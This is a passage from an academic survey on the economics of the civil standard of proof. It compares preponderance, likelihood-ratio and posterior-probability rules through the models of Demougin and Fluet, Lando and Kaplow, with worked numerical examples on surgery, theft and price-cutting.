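In the basic model, the court receives evidence automatically. *Preponderance of Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet 2002), an earlier version of the argument, found that preponderance still gives the strongest incentives to take care when one side has better access to the evidence and both may distort it. The standard stays the same in that case, but the court should change how much weight it gives to the evidence it sees.

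Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, calculated this weight for a case in which both sides have a basic file and each may also have a second one. Neither side can forge evidence, but either can withhold an unhelpful file. In one numerical example, the basic file is 1.7 times as probable after low care as after high care. The table shows how this ratio changes when the second file is missing and the court accounts for each side's reasons to withhold it.

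| Who can usually get the second file | Likelihood ratio for low care when only the basic file appears | Result under preponderance |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally often | 1.7 | Liability |
| Claimant 80% of the time, defendant 60% | about 0.95 | No liability |
| Claimant 60% of the time, defendant 80% | about 3 | Liability |

If the claimant is usually better informed, the missing file probably contained nothing that would have helped the claim. If the defendant is better informed, the file was probably bad for the defence. The same missing file can therefore decide the case for either side, even though the court applies the same standard, a ratio above 1, in both situations.

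Inferences from silence create another difficulty, because preponderance is then consistent with two patterns of behavior, one of which deters carelessness better than the other. Suppose a patient has only the basic file and the surgeon usually has the rest. If courts hold silent surgeons liable, surgeons with good records will produce them, so silence will suggest carelessness. If courts clear silent surgeons, even a surgeon with excellent records has no reason to pay to produce them. The court then learns nothing from his silence, and again seems right to clear him. Game theorists call each pattern an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.

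Demougin and Fluet showed that this problem arises whenever both sides are likely enough to have the second file and its contents could change the result. A legislature or a higher court can help by announcing which side has to produce the further evidence. This leads everyone to the better equilibrium without changing the standard of proof. But the rule has to cover a wide class of cases, so it will sometimes put the burden on the wrong side.

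An active judge can do this case by case. In Germany, a judge may warn a party that the court is likely to rule against it unless it produces more convincing evidence. If such warnings bind the judge, only the better equilibrium remains in the model. Non-binding warnings have the same effect if the parties believe the credible ones.

The argument is harder to extend to the cost of producing evidence. In *Preponderance of the Evidence*, Demougin and Fluet (2000) concluded that when information about the defendant's behaviour is costly to produce, preponderance is the only standard compatible with a negligence rule that is efficient in both costs and incentives. Seven years later, they wrote that concern about the cost of presenting evidence would seem to favour a stricter standard, because fewer people would sue. But if the defendant had to produce the evidence because he could do so more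 cheaply, more people might sue, and a stricter standard for the defendant would encourage them further. They doubted that any reasonably simple rule could handle these interactions. Their later model also leaves out settlements and the effort litigants put into finding evidence.

### When the strongest deterrence is the best deterrence

Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, reached the same rule by a similar argument and then asked when a legal system should use it. His main conditions are that only efficiency matters, not fairness, that people are risk-neutral, that penalties cost society nothing, and that people who obey the law can still be sued.

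Risk-averse people, who would pay to avoid an uncertain loss, still respond most strongly to preponderance, but exposing them to the risk of a penalty is itself a harm. Suppose some evidence turns up in 5.1% of careless operations and 5% of careful ones. If the court imposes liability on that evidence, it widens the gap between a careless and a careful surgeon's chance of liability by only 0.1 percentage points, while every careful surgeon bears a further 5% risk of paying. Lando concludes that the court should disregard such weak evidence and use a stricter standard.

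He applies the same reasoning to penalties that are costly to impose, and he counts litigation as one of those costs. A fine that only transfers money may be worth imposing on evidence only slightly stronger than an even balance. But if each finding of liability also takes up lawyers' time, it has to deter enough harm to justify that expense.

The condition about lawsuits against the innocent matters because the risk of mistaken liability makes care less rewarding. A careful driver, for example, may still have an accident and end up in court. The argument fails where obeying the law prevents any investigation, as when a would-be murderer decides not to kill. Lando thinks the argument applies to speeding, careless driving and breach of contract, and surgery is similar because careful operations can go wrong.

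Preponderance can also deter too much. Suppose the loss in the surgical example is only 1,000, which the surgeon can pay in full. Care prevents 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 of expected loss, but under preponderance surgeons will spend up to 130 on it. Those whose care costs between 100 and 130 spend more than it saves. The surgeon's limited wealth prevents this in the original model, because the threat of paying 1,000 for a loss of 5,000 is always too weak.

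Fluet (2006), in *Liability Rules under Evidentiary Uncertainty*, studied injurers who can pay in full and can choose any level of care, not just high or low as in the earlier model. If the evidence is informative enough, a court can induce exactly the right amount of care by finding negligence only when too little care is *sufficiently* more likely than due care. A bare preponderance would make people take too many precautions. To test whether the cutoff is right, Fluet imagines an outsider who knows how the court decides but learns only that an accident happened and the defendant won. At the right cutoff, the outsider's best estimate is that the defendant took exactly the care the law required. If the outsider would instead infer extraordinary care, the court is finding negligence too readily.

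Under these conditions, the argument applies only to cases in which ordinary damages do not deter enough. Where courts can award more than the victim lost, the argument supports preponderance for a different reason. Demougin and Fluet point out that preponderance achieves a given level of care with the smallest award. In the original example, making the surgeons spend up to 500 on care would take an award of about 3,850 under preponderance, but 5,000 if the court imposed liability only on bad evidence. The surgeons would still need enough wealth to pay the award.

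### Counting wrong verdicts as a harm in themselves

Demougin and Fluet give judicial error separate weight by attaching a cost to each wrong verdict. The cost is the same whether the court wrongly holds a defendant liable or wrongly clears one. The best standard then depends on how much deterrence a court has to give up for each error it avoids.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose high care costs at most 100 in 85% of operations and at most 130 in 90%, and the loss is still 5,000. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 operations.

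| | Liability on bad or mixed evidence | Liability on bad evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Careful operations | 900 | 850 |
| Accidents | 110 | 115 |
| Mistaken liability | 45 | 17 |
| Mistaken exoneration | 2 | 12 |
| All wrong verdicts | 47 | 29 |

The stricter standard leads to five more accidents and 18 fewer wrong verdicts. The extra accidents cost 25,000, but surgeons save about 5,750 by taking less care, if care in the 50 affected operations would have cost 115 on average. The net cost is 19,250, or about 1,070 for each wrong verdict avoided. Someone who thinks a wrong verdict does more harm than that should prefer the stricter standard. If the loss from each accident were 10,000 instead of 5,000, the net cost per wrong verdict avoided would be about 2,460. This matches the general result that a court that cares about error should move closer to preponderance as accidents become more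 harmful.

Demougin and Fluet found that if errors matter in themselves, the court should almost always accept a little less than the greatest possible deterrence. The court can reach any such level with a cutoff that favours surgeons or with one that favours patients. If most surgeons are careful, the court makes fewer mistakes with the cutoff that favours surgeons, so patients should have to prove carelessness to a standard above preponderance. If most surgeons are careless, they should have to prove that they were careful, also to a standard above preponderance. The best ratio depends on the size of the loss, the cost of care and how much care reduces accidents, so no single number works everywhere.

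This pattern reminded them of courts in civil-law countries, whose legal tradition comes from continental Europe and relies on comprehensive codes. These countries generally have no lower standard for civil cases. In France, a judge decides according to *intime conviction*, or personal conviction, which common-law lawyers usually take to mean near certainty. The American law professors Emily Sherwin and Kevin Clermont had argued in 2002 that such a demanding standard makes judgments look more legitimate, because the public believes that judges accept only what is nearly certain. They had also noticed that the standard varies in practice and that civil-law courts shift the burden between parties more readily than common-law courts do.

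Demougin and Fluet suggest that the variation has a purpose. A court that tries both to avoid errors and to deter carelessness would have to adjust its standard to the case, and its decisions would look inconsistent to an outsider. Common-law courts can follow one simple rule because, on this view, they pursue only deterrence. This reverses the usual picture, in which common-law courts seek the truth with their 50% standard and civil-law courts sacrifice accuracy for appearances.

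The explanation is ingenious, but Demougin and Fluet offer little evidence that it is right, and they do not claim to have settled the matter. The fact they set out to explain is itself uncertain. In the survey, Fluet mentions another reading, by the Italian legal scholar Michele Taruffo, in which personal conviction means only that judges may weigh the evidence as they see fit. Quebec also fits awkwardly, because its private law belongs to the civil-law tradition, yet its Civil Code accepts proof that a fact is more probable than not, unless a statute requires more.

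Another problem is that the effect is small. In the example with 1,000 operations, the stricter standard requires bad evidence. Since 85% of the operations are careful, a surgeon with an accident and bad evidence is only about 51% likely to have been careless. Read as a posterior probability, the stricter standard therefore amounts to "more likely than not". The model gives a reason to require a likelihood ratio above 1, but the weight on error would have to be much larger to justify the 90% that some scholars attach to full conviction.

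### What a verdict does to a reputation

A surgeon who loses a malpractice case may also lose the respect of colleagues and patients. Deffains and Fluet (2012), in *The Role of Social Interactions in the Design of Legal Regimes*, added this loss of reputation to the model. In their version, some people take care on principle, and the rest would like others to think that they do too. The public learns that a court has found someone negligent but does not study the evidence.

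If *D* is the damages and *R* the value of the esteem lost through an adverse verdict, a surgeon who is certain to face a suit after an accident now takes care when

*c* ≤ (*p*ₗαₗ − *p*ₕαₕ)(*D* + *R*)

The standard of proof affects both brackets. In the surgical example, a careless surgeon is 3.6 times as likely as a careful one to be found negligent under preponderance (0.18 against 0.05), and six times as likely if the court requires bad evidence (0.12 against 0.02). A finding of negligence under the stricter standard is therefore a clearer sign of carelessness and does more damage to a surgeon's reputation.

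When findings of negligence are rare, the best standard is therefore stricter than preponderance. At a likelihood ratio of 1, raising the standard slightly barely reduces the first bracket but noticeably increases the second. This result does not determine how much stricter the standard should be. Suppose that damages are 1,000 and that a finding under preponderance costs the surgeon 500 in reputation. Surgeons then take care costing up to 0.13 × 1,500 = 195. Requiring bad evidence lowers the first bracket to 0.10, so it would induce more care only if the loss of reputation rose above 950.

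Deffains and Fluet conclude that defendants should instead have to prove their care, to a standard above preponderance, if a court would find more than half of all the people engaged in an activity negligent. An adverse verdict is then so common that it carries little disgrace, and people gain esteem by avoiding one. The higher standard makes escaping liability a mark of distinction. Deffains and Fluet expect this situation to be unusual, since most people who drive or operate in a given period neither cause an accident nor face a suit.

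The same concern for esteem is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. An adverse verdict under strict liability shows that a surgeon caused harm, which can happen to anyone, while a finding of negligence is also evidence that the surgeon was careless. As more people take care on principle, a finding of negligence sets the remaining offenders further apart, which gives them a stronger reason to take care too. Under strict liability, more people taking care on principle can either strengthen or weaken that reason.

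The revised version, *The Role of Social Image Concerns in the Design of Legal Regimes* (Deffains and Fluet 2013), extends the argument to regulators who impose fines. It also cites an experiment by Vera Angelova and colleagues in which half of the participants paid for safety measures even though they faced no liability and the other participants could not identify them. The experiment supports the assumption that some people take care on principle. It does not show that losing in court becomes more disgraceful when courts demand stronger proof, and the argument for a higher standard depends on that claim. The argument also requires the public to hear about the cases. Deffains and Fluet assume that the public learns of settlements as well as verdicts, but they acknowledge that defendants would pay to keep settlements confidential.

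The stigma a verdict carries may depend on the standard that a country's courts have long used. Deffains and Fluet (2007), in *Legal versus Normative Incentives under Judicial Error*, found that a society can settle into either strict proof with strong stigma or weaker proof with weaker stigma. If a country whose courts have long used preponderance raised its standard, reputations might therefore change little at first, because people would still treat a finding of negligence as the weak signal it used to be.

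## Kaplow's argument against any fixed probability

In Demougin and Fluet's model, surgeons choose how carefully to operate, but they always operate. A real surgeon can turn a patient away. In the example where surgeons have wealth of 1,000, a careful surgeon expects to pay 50 per operation under preponderance and 20 if the court requires bad evidence. A careful surgeon who would earn 40 from an operation after the cost of care will therefore perform it under the stricter standard but refuse it under preponderance.

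In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), Kaplow built decisions of this kind into a model of the standard of proof. He found that, in this model, no single likelihood ratio or probability is right for every kind of case. The best standard depends on how much harm the forbidden act does, how valuable the harmless acts that resemble it are, and how many people would change their behaviour if the standard changed.

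### Two errors that affect different people

Kaplow divides people into two groups. People in the first group can do something that benefits them and harms others, such as cutting prices to drive out a rival. People in the second group can do something that looks similar but harms nobody, such as cutting prices to attract customers. Anyone can also choose not to act. The authorities examine some acts of each kind, and a court penalises those for which the evidence is strong enough.

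People act if they gain more than the expected sanction, which is the chance that the authorities examine the act, times the chance that the court then penalises it, times the size of the penalty. Harmful acts usually leave stronger evidence, so they carry a higher expected sanction, which deters people from committing them. Because courts make mistakes, harmless acts carry an expected sanction too, and it discourages some people from doing them, an effect called chilling.

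Mistaken exoneration encourages people considering harmful acts, while mistaken liability discourages people considering harmless ones. In the earlier models, both errors affect the same person, a surgeon choosing between high and low care, and both weaken the surgeon's incentive to choose high care.

Real people may have more options than this, such as a choice among a harmful act, a harmless one and doing nothing. Some people deterred from the harmful act would then switch to the harmless one, which adds to the benefit of deterrence. Some people chilled from the harmless act would switch to the harmful one, which adds to the harm from chilling. Kaplow expects this switching to make both effects larger without changing the nature of the trade-off.

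### The condition for the best standard

The model uses these symbols, with the subscript 1 for harmful acts and 0 for harmless ones:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | What a person gains by acting |
| *h* | The harm that a harmful act does to others |
| π | The share of acts that the authorities examine |
| *s* | The penalty |
| *p*₁, *p*₀ | The chance that the court penalises an act once the authorities have examined it |
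| *b*₁, *b*₀ | The gain at which a person is indifferent between acting and not acting, equal to π*p*₁*s* and π*p*₀*s* |
| *f*₁(*b*), *f*₀(*b*) | How densely the possible gains cluster around *b* in each group |
| γ | The number of opportunities for harmless acts per opportunity for a harmful one |
| *p*₀′ | How much *p*₀ rises per unit rise in *p*₁ when the court relaxes its standard |

Social welfare is

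*W* = ∫ (*b* − *h*) *f*₁(*b*) d*b* + γ ∫ *b* *f*₀(*b*) d*b*

The first term integrates over gains above *b*₁ and gives what people gain from the harmful acts that go ahead, minus the harm those acts do. The second integrates over gains above *b*₀ and gives what people gain from the harmless acts that go ahead. Penalties do not appear, because Kaplow assumes that imposing them costs society nothing.

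Suppose that the court relaxes its standard slightly. If the original standard was the best one, the benefit of the extra deterrence must equal the cost of the extra chilling:

*f*₁(*b*₁) × π*s* × (*h* − *b*₁) = γ × *p*₀′ × *f*₀(*b*₀) × π*s* × *b*₀

On the left, *f*₁(*b*₁) × π*s* measures how many people the change deters. Each of them spares others the harm *h* but gives up a gain of *b*₁. Kaplow assumes that penalties are too weak to deter every act that does more harm than good, so *h* is larger than *b*₁. On the right, γ × *p*₀′ × *f*₀(*b*₀) × π*s* measures how many people the change chills. Each of them gives up a gain of *b*₀ without benefiting anyone else.

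*p*₀′ is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, as the full version of the model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) shows explicitly. If the evidence at the threshold is five times as probable after a harmful act as after a harmless one, relaxing the standard raises *p*₀ by only a fifth as much as it raises *p*₁.

### Working through an example

In an illustration from Kaplow's longer article, a lower standard raises the expected sanction from 100 to 110 for harmful acts and from 10 to 12 for harmless ones. This newly deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from a harmful act, since those who would gain less were already deterred and those who would gain more still act. If each harmful act causes a loss of 300 and the people who stop would have gained 105 on average, society is better off by 195 for each act deterred. The lower standard also chills harmless acts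 worth between 10 and 12, for an average loss of 11 per act.

The right decision then depends on how many people are in these ranges. Suppose the change deters 50 harmful acts and chills 200 harmless ones. The gain is 50 × 195 = 9,750 and the loss is 200 × 11 = 2,200, so the court should lower its standard. If each of the 50 harmful acts caused only 110 in harm and the change chilled 1,000 harmless acts, the gain would be 50 × 5 = 250 and the loss 1,000 × 11 = 11,000. A small move in the opposite direction has roughly the opposite effects, so the court should raise its standard in that case.

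The result also depends on the expected sanctions before the change. If the expected sanction for harmful acts rose from 275 to 285, the people deterred would each have gained about 280 from acting. Since each act does 300 in harm, deterring 50 of them would be worth only 1,000, less than the chilling cost of 2,200. If the expected sanction for harmless acts rose from 60 to 62 instead of from 10 to 12, each chilled act would mean a loss of about 61, or 12,200 for 200 acts. Relaxing the standard therefore tends to become less worthwhile the further a court goes, because each extra deterred act brings a smaller benefit and each extra chilled act a larger loss.

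Kaplow uses river pollution to explain why the number of people near the margin can vary so much. If most firms already dispose of their waste properly, or if nearly all ignore the law because the expected sanction is far smaller than what they save by polluting, a slightly lower standard of proof changes little. Lowering the standard slightly deters many more firms only if many are nearly indifferent between complying and polluting.

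Counting a wrongdoer's gain as a social benefit is fairly natural for pollution, where the gain is the money a firm saves by not buying cleaner equipment. It is controversial for some crimes, and Kaplow notes that one can leave such gains out. In the example, deterring each act would then be worth the full 300 or 110, for a total of 15,000 or 5,500. Lowering the standard would still be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

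### How little the three rules have in common

One can rewrite Kaplow's condition, the deterrence-only condition and the 50% posterior condition as thresholds that the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed. In the table, *F*₁ and *F*₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless opportunities, respectively, whose gain is below a given level, so people take a share 1 − *F*₁(*b*₁) of the harmful opportunities and 1 − *F*₀(*b*₀) of the harmless ones.

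| Aim | Condition at the threshold | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest deterrence, with no chilling | *p*₀′ = 1 | 1 |
| Posterior probability above 50% | 1 − *F*₁(*b*₁) = γ*p*₀′[1 − *F*₀(*b*₀)] | Number of harmless acts ÷ number of harmful acts |
| Best balance of deterrence and chilling | *f*₁(*b*₁)(*h* − *b*₁) = γ*p*₀′*f*₀(*b*₀)*b*₀ | γ*f*₀(*b*₀)*b*₀ ÷ *f*₁(*b*₁)(*h* − *b*₁) |

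All three conditions contain *p*₀′ because they depend on how well the evidence separates harmful acts from harmless ones. The second and third also share γ. But the 50% rule depends on how many people act, while the best standard depends on how many would change their minds if the standard moved slightly. A million people who will cut their prices whatever the courts do affect the posterior probability but not the marginal benefit of deterrence or the marginal cost of chilling.

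Only the third condition contains the harm, *h*. It is absent from the 50% condition because the harmfulness of an act says nothing directly about who did it. It drops out of the deterrence-only condition for a different reason. When both errors affect the same decision, a slightly lower standard changes welfare by an amount proportional to

*f*(*b*) × (*h* − *b*) × (1 − *p*₀′)

where *b* is now the gain of a person who is indifferent between the harmful act and the alternative. The harm determines how much each deterred act is worth, but the expression is zero only when *p*₀′ is 1. With the figures from the example, the gap between the two expected sanctions grows from 90 to 98. In a deterrence-only model, this is an improvement whether the harm is 300 or 110.

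The three rules can lead to opposite decisions. In the example, the expected sanction rises by 10 for harmful acts and by 2 for harmless ones. If the authorities examine both kinds at the same rate, the evidence that now leads to liability is five times as likely after a harmful act as after a harmless one. The next table adds assumed numbers of acts that go ahead.

| | Serious harm, little chilling | Slight harm, much chilling |
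|---|---|---|
| Harm from each harmful act | 300 | 110 |
| Gain from deterrence | 9,750 | 250 |
| Cost of chilling | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| Harmful acts that go ahead | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless acts that go ahead | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Posterior probability, given the extra evidence | 33% | 83% |
| Decision under the 50% rule | No liability | Liability |
| Decision that balances deterrence and chilling | Liability | No liability |

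The court should impose liability in the first case although the defendant is probably innocent, and refuse to in the second although the defendant is probably guilty. Kaplow proves that the best standard can correspond to almost any posterior probability, because changing the number of people who are far from the margin changes the posterior probability without affecting the balance between deterrence and chilling. The same argument applies to a fixed standard of 75% or 95%.

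The formula based on the costs of the two errors doesn't solve the problem either. In the second case, a chilled act costs 11 and a failure to deter costs 5, so the formula gives a standard of 11 / (11 + 5), or about 69%. The 83% probability exceeds this standard, yet the cost of imposing liability is 44 times the benefit. The formula weights the costs by the number of right and wrong verdicts, when the relevant numbers are the 1,000 harmless acts and 50 harmful acts that imposing liability would prevent. Kaplow also objects to treating the two costs as constants, since both vary with the standard.

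Kaplow's model conflicts with the familiar legal view, which the English judge Lord Denning endorsed in *Bater v. Bater* (1950), that more serious crimes require clearer proof. In the model, greater harm calls for weaker proof if everything else stays the same, while more opportunities for harmless acts call for stronger proof. If the harm is negligible and the court could discourage many useful acts, the best standard may come close to immunity from liability.

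### Why a good record of verdicts can mislead

Many people judge a legal system by the share of its findings of liability that are correct. Kaplow argues that this can make an excellent system look terrible. Suppose the law deters nearly all harmful acts and discourages almost no harmless ones. The courts hear 10 cases about harmful acts and 10,000 about harmless ones, and decide 98% of each kind correctly. They correctly hold about 10 people liable and mistakenly hold 200 liable. Mistaken findings outnumber correct ones twenty to one because the law has already prevented most of the harm.

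A court can avoid every mistaken finding of liability without deterring anyone. In another of Kaplow's examples, drivers put money in parking meters only to avoid fines. The police hand out tickets at random, without checking the meters, and a court flips a coin to decide whether to uphold each one. Since paying makes no difference to the chance of a fine, nobody pays, and every driver the court fines has therefore broken the law.

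Other measures have similar problems. The police could raise the share of correct verdicts by arresting large numbers of unlikely suspects, nearly all of whom the courts would clear. Another measure is whether error rates are equal for harmful and harmless acts. If the authorities catch fewer than half of the people who do harm, more than half of the harmful acts go unpunished. Unless the authorities catch more of those people, the courts could equalise the rates only by penalising more than half of the people who did nothing harmful.

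A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of mistaken findings of liability. Suppose the courts hear 1,000 cases about harmless acts and wrongly impose liability in 100 of them, or 10%. A stricter standard reduces the error rate to 8%, but the lower risk encourages more people to act, and the number of these cases grows to 1,500. The courts now make 120 mistaken findings. Kaplow shows that this happens when enough people are close to indifferent about whether to act. The extra mistakes arise because the stricter standard chills fewer harmless acts, which is a benefit.

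These measures are still informative if verdicts do not affect behaviour, or if a wrong verdict is an injustice in itself. Kaplow objects to using them to measure how well a system balances deterrence and chilling. The parking court should worry anyone who cares about that balance, even though it punishes no innocent people.

### How much a court needs to know

Kaplow's condition requires information that few courts have, such as how many firms would stop cutting prices if the expected penalty rose slightly. He responds that a court needs nearly all of this information to apply the 50% rule properly.

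A posterior probability depends on the mix of harmful and harmless acts before the court. That mix depends on how people respond to the expected sanctions, which depend on the standard of proof. So anyone choosing the threshold that corresponds to 50% must know the range of gains from both kinds of act, the penalty, the share of acts that the authorities examine and the strength of the evidence each kind of act leaves. Calculating the best standard requires only one more piece of information, the size of the harm. Courts often have to estimate the harm anyway, because ordinary civil damages are supposed to equal it.

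The same feedback can make the 50% rule ambiguous. Suppose that 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless acts go ahead, and that evidence at the current threshold is equally probable after either kind, so the posterior probability of harm at the threshold is 50%. The court then raises the threshold to evidence that is 1.5 times as probable after a harmful act as after a harmless one. The stricter standard encourages both kinds of act, raising harmful acts to 1,100 and harmless acts to 3,000. The odds of harm at the new threshold are 1,100 × 1.5 to 3,000, so the posterior probability is about 35%. A defendant whose case only just meets the stricter standard is therefore less likely to have done harm than one whose case only just met the old standard.

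If the probability can fall as well as rise when the threshold goes up, it may cross 50% more than once, and several thresholds will then satisfy the rule. Kaplow points out that there may also be none. When nearly all opportunities are harmless, even the strongest available evidence may leave the probability below 50%. How often either problem arises is an empirical question that he does not try to answer.

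The claim about information is more convincing for a legislature designing a new standard than for a court applying an old one. Kaplow concedes that if a threshold has been in force for some time, one might check whether it meets the 50% rule from the existing mix of cases, if that mix can be observed. Finding the best standard requires knowing how many people would change their behaviour under a different standard, which even a perfect record of past cases would not show. For example, someone could know that half of all defendants in price-cutting cases had done nothing harmful without knowing how many other firms had decided not to cut prices. The 50% rule can therefore be easier to apply in a settled area of law, although the mix of cases is also difficult to estimate.

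Kaplow does not think simplicity would justify the 50% rule anyway, because flipping a coin would be even simpler. But this reply works only against a rule that has little connection to welfare, so it is weaker against a simple rule that does nearly as well as a complicated one.

### The case for a simple rule

If preponderance is read as a likelihood ratio above 1, a court can apply it without knowing how much care costs different people, how many of them are careful or how large the loss is. It has this advantage where chilling is small because people will carry on a socially valuable activity anyway, as Demougin and Fluet assume.

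This makes the decision easy to delegate. A legislature can tell courts to treat the two sides as equally likely to be right at the start, ignore evidence about what people like the defendant tend to do, and decide for the side that the remaining evidence favours. The same instruction works for surgery and driving. Because the ratio of 1 does not depend on how many people are careful, it also avoids the feedback that can give the 50% posterior rule several thresholds or none. The court still has to judge how probable the evidence is under each account, as it would under any of the other rules.

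Kaplow accepts that the rule is right in this special case. He objects to calling it preponderance, a word he reserves for a posterior probability, but the name does not affect whether courts should use the rule. His main objection is that the special case is rare. Chilling seems important to him in many settings, perhaps most, including share offerings, contracts and medical treatment as well as price cuts.

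How much chilling it takes to overturn the simple rule depends heavily on who loses when people stop acting. In the earlier example with 1,000 operations, preponderance brought a net gain of 19,250 over the stricter standard, before counting the harm of wrong verdicts. But it may drive away surgeons who would earn between 20 and 50 from an operation. If only those earnings were lost, at an average of 35 per operation, surgeons would have to refuse about 550 operations to cancel the gain. If each operation is also worth 2,000 to a patient who cannot find another surgeon, ten refusals are enough to cancel it.

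Kaplow's basic model includes only the first kind of loss, because a harmless act in it benefits only the person who does it. He says one could easily add benefits to others. Where those benefits are large, chilling is a more serious problem than his example suggests.

Demougin and Fluet acknowledge part of the difficulty. They note that awards larger than the victim's loss make it more expensive to take up a risky activity, such as medicine, at all. Ordinary damages can have a similar effect when courts wrongly impose them on careful people. The simple rule also needs adjusting for reasons unrelated to chilling, such as the effects on reputation that Deffains and Fluet studied.

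Kaplow accepts that preponderance may still be useful as a practical instruction. He suggests estimating the best threshold for a type of case, finding out what threshold courts would apply under different wordings, and choosing the wording that brings them closest to the best one. Preponderance might work best in some areas, and requiring clear and convincing evidence, or only a reasonable basis for the claim, might work better in others. The instruction could also specify a likelihood ratio, but the ratio would have to vary by type of case. Jurors may already think about consequences when they decide whether a claim is "more likely than not", in which case the wording matters less than the theory suggests.

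### When each model fits

The choice between the models depends largely on what people would do instead of the harmful act. A firm that does not cut its prices faces no risk of a predatory pricing suit, so requiring weaker proof always gives it a stronger reason not to cut them, even when the required likelihood ratio falls below 1. The court's only reason to stop lowering the standard is the harm to legitimate price-cutting. Kaplow describes this situation, in which the best standard can lie far above or far below preponderance.

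A driver who slows down can still end up in court, so accepting ever weaker proof eventually reduces deterrence. The best ratio is therefore close to 1 as long as few people would give up driving. If some would, the ratio should be a little higher, because a slightly stricter standard barely reduces deterrence and even a small reduction in chilling is worthwhile.

In medicine, the standard of proof can affect both how carefully surgeons operate and whether some patients receive an operation. A surgeon on emergency duty who has to treat whoever arrives can respond to the law only by taking more or less care, and a likelihood ratio of 1 suits that case fairly well. A surgeon who chooses patients can also refuse the ones most likely to have complications, and a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't take account of that effect.

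## Whether a court should count base rates

Even when surgeons cannot turn patients away, the arguments for preponderance support two different rules. A court that wants to make as few mistakes as possible must find a surgeon liable when the posterior probability of carelessness is above 50%. A court that wants to give surgeons the strongest reason to take care must find liability when the likelihood ratio is above 1. The posterior probability depends on how common carelessness is, but the likelihood ratio does not. Scholars have called both rules preponderance. The two rules give the same verdict if half of all surgeons are careless, but otherwise they can give opposite verdicts.

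### When most surgeons are careful

Suppose that 95% of surgeons take care, and that the accident risks and the three kinds of evidence are the same as in the earlier surgical example. The table shows the expected number of accidents in 10,000 operations, 500 of which are careless. The likelihood ratios include the evidence from the accident itself.

| Evidence after an accident | Careless surgeons | Careful surgeons | Likelihood ratio for carelessness | Probability of carelessness |
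|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | 190 | 6 | 24% |
| Mixed | 30 | 285 | 2 | about 10% |
| Good | 10 | 475 | 0.4 | 2% |

A court that requires a likelihood ratio above 1 imposes liability when the evidence is bad or mixed. It holds 90 careless surgeons liable, but also 475 careful ones, and it clears 10 careless ones, so it makes 485 mistakes. A court that counts base rates never finds the probability of carelessness above 50%, so it clears everyone and makes only 100 mistakes.

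Once surgeons realise that they will never lose, however, the law gives them no reason to take care. Those who were careful only to avoid liability will stop, and carelessness will spread until bad evidence again makes it more likely than not that a surgeon was careless. This happens when more than one surgeon in seven is careless, because bad evidence is six times as likely with low care. In this example, a court that counts base rates cannot keep more than about 86% of surgeons careful unless they have some other reason to take care.

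### Committing to ignore what the court knows

The trial comes after the operation. If nearly all surgeons are careful, holding this one liable on unfavorable evidence will probably be a mistake. But surgeons were careful because they expected courts to impose liability on such evidence. A court that decides each case by its best guess about what happened removes the threat that made surgeons careful, and the guess was correct only because they were careful.

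Lando compares the court to an employer who can observe a worker's results but not his effort. The employer sets the pay so that the worker will choose to work hard, and therefore knows that he does. If the results are poor, the worker was probably unlucky, but the employer must still withhold the reward, because workers would soon stop working hard if employers always forgave bad luck. The penalty depends on the likelihood ratio even though nobody doubts that the worker worked hard.

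Demougin and Fluet show that a court that starts from the true share of careful people and applies the 50% rule will generally fail to give the best incentives. They propose that the court instead start from "normative" odds of 1 to 1, chosen for their effect on behaviour rather than their accuracy. The court then acts as if it were minimising errors with no idea how surgeons usually behave.

Excluding evidence helps a court keep this commitment, because a judge cannot rely on a surgeon's reputation if nobody mentions it. Exclusion works less well for general knowledge, because a judge who has heard hundreds of malpractice cases will have some idea of how many surgeons are careless and can only try to set it aside. In *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, Laudan (2013) was willing to ask this of jurors in criminal trials, who would ignore what they know about conviction rates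 and begin by acknowledging that they have seen no proof of guilt.

### Group statistics and character

Lando illustrates the argument with two subcultures. Hardly anyone in the first would consider stealing, while almost everyone in the second steals whenever it pays. The police arrest one person from each, and the evidence against them is identical. Lando argues that if the only aim is deterrence, the court should reach the same verdict in both cases, even though the person from the second group is far more likely to be guilty.

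As an example of what happens otherwise, suppose that 1% of the people apprehended from the first group stole something, and 90% of those from the second. Suppose also that the evidence points to theft in 75% of cases where the person stole and in 25% of cases where they did not.

| | Probability of theft if the evidence points to it | Probability of theft if the evidence points away from it |
|---|---|---|
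| First group | 3% | 0.3% |
| Second group | 96% | 75% |

A court that counted base rates would clear everyone from the first group and penalise everyone from the second. The evidence would never affect the result, so anyone who expected to be arrested whether or not they stole would gain nothing by being honest. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, members of both groups are three times as likely to be penalised if they steal as if they don't.

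Lando applies this idea by separating evidence about the disputed act, such as testimony from a witness who saw the theft, from information about the type of person who may have done it, such as the defendant's race, social class or earlier offences. Lando does not count this information as evidence because it is not in itself about what happened this time.

Demougin and Fluet argue that common-law courts preserve incentives to take care by excluding evidence of character and of similar conduct on other occasions. Their reasoning applies to good reputations as well as bad ones. If female physicians were generally more careful and courts took this into account, a female physician could take more risks before a court would hold her liable.

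The rationale still assumes that penalties cost society nothing and that wrong verdicts do no harm in themselves. The models also treat each decision separately. If a finding of negligence could count against a surgeon in later cases, he would have a further reason to avoid the first one, which might offset some of the later harm to his incentives.

### Kaplow's objection and his likelihood-ratio tests

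Kaplow objects that neither Demougin and Fluet nor Lando has justified the preponderance rule, because courts understand "more likely than not" as a statement about the person before them, given everything they know. This is a posterior probability, so it depends on base rates. Lando had made the opposite complaint about Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser, who equated preponderance with a probability of 0.5. In Lando's view, a standard of proof concerns only the weight of the evidence.

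Kaplow is right about how courts usually define the standard, but Lando's reading fits better with the information they refuse to hear. Neither point settles which rule is better, and the two sides disagree less about that than the dispute over the name suggests.

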